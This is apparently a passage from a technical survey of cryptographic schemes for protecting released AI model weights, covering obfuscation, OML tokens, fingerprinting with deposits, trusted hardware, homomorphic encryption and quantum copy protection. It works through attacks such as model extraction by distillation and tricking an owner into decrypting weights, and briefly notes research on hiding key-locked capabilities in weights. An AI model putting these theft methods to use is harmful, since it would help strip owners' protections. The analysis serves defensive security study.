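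Suegami and colleagues estimate that their method makes one step of the process at least $2^{118}$ times faster, which mainly shows how slow that step was before. They still describe iO as far from practical. PSE's *Machina iO*, a project backed by the Ethereum Foundation, planned in its roadmap to obfuscate functions with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, a 100-token prompt has 1,700 bits at 17 bits per token, and a language model performs billions of multiplications on it.

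### OML: a token for every input

OML, which stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", is a formal description of what the owner of a distributed model would like to have. As with the deletable check in the first section, each input $x$ needs a token $p_x$, which is the owner's signature on the fingerprint $h(x)$. If $M_{\text{oml}}$ is the locked model and $d$ measures how much two answers differ, the model should satisfy

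$$d\big(M_{\text{oml}}(x,p_x),M(x)\big)\le\epsilon_{\text{utility}}\quad\text{and}\quad d\big(M_{\text{oml}}(x,p),M(x)\big)>\epsilon_{\text{robust}}$$

for every invalid token $p$, where $\epsilon_{\text{robust}}$ is larger than $\epsilon_{\text{utility}}$. A third number, $\epsilon_{\text{overhead}}$, limits the extra computation.

Cheng and colleagues define security through two games. In both, the attacker has the locked file, can read and change all of it, and has obtained $N$ approved answers.

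- *Extraction*: the attacker builds a model $M'$ that needs no tokens. A referee then picks a new input, and the attacker wins if the answer from $M'$ is within $\epsilon_{\text{utility}}$ of the original's.
- *Forgery*: the referee picks a new input, and the attacker wins by producing a token that gets a good answer from the locked model.

A scheme is resistant if every attacker with limited time has only a small probability of winning. In the extraction game, the limit on that probability can't be lower than an attacker's chance of winning without the stolen file. If a free model gives good enough answers to 84% of inputs, an attacker can submit it as $M'$ and win 84% of the time.

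"Loyal" means that the owner can also refuse dangerous requests before the model answers them. But if $h(x)$ is an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint, the owner can't tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Sending the owner the full input would solve this but give up the privacy that is one of the main reasons to run a model locally.

### Two theorems about attackers

Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can request every answer and store them all in a table. If it is infinite, the attacker can train a model on more and more answers until its average error is as small as desired. The same attacker could copy a model that never left the owner's server, so this weakness isn't specific to OML. An attacker with unlimited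 computing power and a public verification key wouldn't need the owner's answers, because they could try every possible token until one passed the check.

Their second, more encouraging theorem states that if iO exists for a class of models, so does a secure OML scheme for that class. The owner writes a program that checks the signature and outputs $M(x)$ if it is valid and noise if it isn't, then obfuscates the whole program. Forging a token would require forging a signature, which is supposed to be infeasible.

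The argument about extraction is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compare the simple program with another that does the same thing but thoroughly mixes the check into the model. Since nobody can tell the two obfuscated files apart, a method that stripped the check from one would also have to work on the other. They see this as a contradiction, because nobody should be able to separate the check from the model in the mixed version. But this assumes that an inseparable version exists, which is what they needed to prove. For example, the alphabetical obfuscator satisfies iO perfectly, yet the first program on its list might well be a signature check followed by the plain model.

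A signature scheme could close part of this gap if it let the owner replace the public verification key with a fake one that accepts no tokens, without anyone being able to tell the difference. With the fake key, the program outputs only noise, so iO makes its file indistinguishable from that of a program with no model inside. The real file must also hide the model, because otherwise a thief could use it to tell the two keys apart. This proof covers only a thief who has no tokens, and ordinary encryption would stop that thief too. A thief who has bought even one token can see that it works and so knows that the key is real, which means a full proof would have to be more elaborate.

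Cheng and colleagues present indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a theoretical reference point and don't recommend it for practical use. *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* (Schneier, October 2026) reports on research showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, published weights can contain a computation that is very hard to bring out without a secret key.

### A limit on authorized answers

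Every approved answer also gives an attacker a training example, and the third theorem turns this into a number. Let $d$ now stand for the complexity of the family of models that the original belongs to. (The technical name is *pseudo-dimension*, and for neural networks it is usually at least about as large as the number of weights.) Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error that the attacker will accept, with answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ the chance of failure. The attacker can succeed with

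$$N\ge C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

random approved answers, where $C$ is a constant. With $C=1$, a complexity of 10,000 and a tolerance of 0.1,

$$N\approx\frac{10{,}000}{0.1^2}=1{,}000{,}000.$$

The term with $\delta$ hardly matters, since a 5% chance of failure adds only 3 to the 10,000. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of answers:

| Complexity | Tolerance | Approved answers |
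|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 million |
| 7 billion | 0.1 | 700 billion |

A tolerance of 0.1 allows a crude copy, because an average squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32. A typical error of 0.1 requires a tolerance of 0.01.

The formula gives a number of answers that is *enough* for extraction, but a clever attacker may need far fewer, so an owner can't treat these figures as a safe limit. For yes-or-no answers, Cheng and colleagues mention a better bound that grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Even fewer can be enough in practice, since the distilled CIFAR-10 copies described earlier needed only 25,000 answers. A thief can also start from a public model, which already has most of the abilities that training on the answers would give it.

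Cheng and colleagues make the mistake themselves in *Melange*, a design in which the owner protects some layers with cryptography or a TEE and merely disguises the rest. They argue that the price per answer, multiplied by the number of answers needed to relearn the protected layers, sets a provable minimum cost for any attacker. Learning theory does give such minimums, but only for the hardest function in a family, which a real model rarely is, and for a learner who knows nothing else about the function.

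The theorem may also overstate what an attacker can do, because it ignores computing time. It assumes that the attacker can find the model that best fits the answers, which may be very difficult for a large network. If customers can pool their answers, any limit on the number of answers has to apply to all of them together, since a thousand customers with 1,000 answers each have a million between them.

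### Fingerprints and deposits

*OML 1.0*, the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, is meant to detect unauthorized use after it happens rather than prevent it, which they call "next-day security". A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, pays a deposit and receives the complete working weights. It must then report every user's question to a central platform, which issues a signed permission and charges for it.

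To catch cheats, the owner first trains secret questions and answers into the model, the kind of mark that an earlier section called a fingerprint. Inspectors pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. If a company's service gives the secret answer and the platform has no record of issuing a permission, the company loses its deposit. When a company fails to report a share $\alpha$ of its questions, $n$ inspections catch it with probability

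$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

Fifty inspections have a 99.5% chance of catching a company that hides 10% of its traffic, but only about a 40% chance if it hides 1%. These figures hold only if every fingerprint still works. Cheng and colleagues found that in models with up to 2,000 fingerprints, about half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. If half are lost, the chance of catching the company that hides 10% falls to 92%.

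In the first tests, a model with about 7 billion weights held around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and later work put 24,576 into Llama-3.1-8B. Owners need many fingerprints because proving a violation usually reveals the question and answer, which the violator can then filter out.

Cheng and colleagues list several things that OML 1.0 doesn't prevent. A company that uses the model only in private goes undetected. The owner can't take the weights back once a company has them. A company may be able to recognize the secret questions, for instance because the answers are suspiciously consistent, and report only those. The model can also do harm before anyone notices, and a deposit doesn't undo that harm.

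The deposit also doesn't deter someone who steals the file, because that person never paid one. OML 1.0 enforces contracts with known companies, and it may work well for that if the deposit is large enough. Cheating becomes unprofitable when the deposit, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the fees the company would save.

### Small pieces of trusted hardware

Before anyone had precisely defined obfuscation, Goldreich and Ostrovsky showed how to protect a program with a small trusted processor. They published the full theory in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (1996). The program and its data stay encrypted in ordinary memory, and the processor holds the key. It fetches and decrypts one item at a time, computes on it, and encrypts the result afresh before writing it back.

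An observer could still learn a lot from *which* addresses the processor reads. If a program looks up a patient in an alphabetical list, the observer can tell from the addresses roughly where the name falls. Goldreich and Ostrovsky had the processor keep moving the data around, so that an observer learns nothing about the program from the sequence of addresses except how long it runs. Their scheme slows down a program of $t$ steps by a factor that grows like $(\log t)^3$, and they proved that any scheme of this kind must slow it down by a factor of at least about $\log t$.

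An ordinary language model has little need to hide its memory access pattern, because it reads the same weights in the same order whatever the prompt. A mixture-of-experts model does reveal some information through its choice of subnetworks. The bigger problem is that the trusted processor has to do all the arithmetic itself, which split inference tries to avoid. Today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) use a similar design but often don't encrypt data afresh each time they write it to memory, and attacks with cheap circuit boards have shown how risky weak memory protection is.

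Hardware can also limit how often a program runs. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum described a program that works for a single input of the user's choice. Software alone can't do this, since the user could copy the program first and run each copy once. Their method combines very simple memory chips with a *garbled circuit*, which works as follows:

1. The owner writes the program as a network of logic gates and gives each wire two random labels, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1.
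2. For each gate, the owner publishes an encrypted table. Someone who holds one label for each input wire can open exactly one entry, which contains the correct label for the output wire.
3. For each input bit, a chip stores the two labels. It hands over the one the user asks for and erases the other.

The user can then follow one path through the circuit without learning what the labels along it represent. A second run needs a new garbled circuit and a new set of chips, because combining old labels with new ones would let the user decrypt more of the tables.

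For a language model, the tables would be enormous. Suppose that a model with 7 billion weights needs 7 billion multiplications per token, that each takes about 100 gates, and that each gate's table takes 32 bytes. That comes to

$$7\times10^9\times100\times32\ \text{bytes}\approx 22\ \text{terabytes}$$

for one token. One-time programs suit small, valuable calculations, such as signing a single document.

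### Computing with encrypted weights

*Homomorphic encryption* needs no trusted hardware on the user's side. The owner publishes encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key. The user encrypts the input, runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and sends the encrypted result to the owner, who decrypts it if the request includes a valid token.

A toy version shows how anyone can calculate with encrypted numbers. Let the secret key be 101, and encrypt a bit by adding it to a multiple of 101 and a small even number. Two encryptions of 1 might be

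$$714=7\times101+6+1\quad\text{and}\quad 407=4\times101+2+1.$$

Someone without the key can multiply them to get 290,598. The owner divides by 101 and gets a remainder of 21, which is odd, so the answer is 1, as it should be for 1 × 1. But the remainders have grown from 7 and 3 to 21. After a few more multiplications they would pass 101 and the answer would be wrong. Real schemes use far larger numbers and regularly refresh the encrypted values to keep this noise down, which takes a lot of computation.

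Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would then take 20 seconds to 33 minutes per token. They consider this infeasible for full-size language models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic did in 2025.

The scheme also lets a thief trick the owner into decrypting the model's weights. An encrypted weight looks like an encrypted answer, so the thief could send in weights instead of answers. In a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each full answer is a list of 128,000 scores. A thief who filled these lists with weights could recover all 7 billion in about 55,000 requests, and could add random numbers beforehand to disguise them. To prevent this, the owner must demand proof that each result came from running the model on the approved input. The scheme is insecure without such a proof, which Cheng and colleagues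 list as optional.

Even a fast version would be of limited practical use. The owner has to be online for every answer and sees it in readable form, so the user gains neither full privacy nor independence from the owner. An owner willing to stay online could instead run the model on its own server with a small fraction of the computation.

The mathematical basis of homomorphic encryption seems reasonably safe. Most practical schemes rely on Ring-LWE, a structured form of LWE, and Anthropic's November results included a quantum attack on some versions of Ring-LWE. But CIRG found that for the structured-lattice encryption standards now in use, this attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible.

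### Programs that nobody can copy

Everything so far concerns ordinary files, which anyone can duplicate perfectly. Quantum states are different, because the laws of physics forbid copying an unknown one. Take a single quantum bit prepared in one of four states in a way that only its maker knows. The best possible attempt to turn it into two good copies succeeds three times in four. For 100 such bits, the chance is

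$$0.75^{100}\approx3\times10^{-13}.$$

In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009), Aaronson asked whether a quantum state could serve as a program. A customer could use the state to compute a function as many times as they like, but nobody could turn it into two states that both work. Repeated use is possible because a measurement whose result is almost certain hardly disturbs the state. The customer therefore needs no tokens or contact with the owner. They can also resell the program, but only by giving it up.

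Aaronson showed that such copy protection is possible for every function that nobody can learn from its outputs, provided that everyone has access to an idealized black box, or oracle. Removing the oracle has proved difficult. In *Secure Software Leasing* (2021), Ananth and La Placa showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that some unlearnable functions can't be copy-protected. Their proof builds on the same idea as that of Barak and colleagues, a program whose secret can be recovered by anyone who has its code. There are positive results for particular cryptographic functions, including the recent *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025), which again uses iO. No existing quantum computer could hold and run a model with billions of weights in copy-protected form.

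Quantum copy protection is restricted to functions that nobody can learn, and better quantum computers wouldn't change that. Suppose that the protected function is $f(x)=ax+b$. A customer can run it on 0 to find $b$, run it on 1, and subtract to find $a$. Anyone can then copy and use the formula without the quantum state. The same holds for any function that someone can reconstruct from its outputs, whatever form the program takes. AI models can be at least partly reconstructed this way, which is why distillation works on them.
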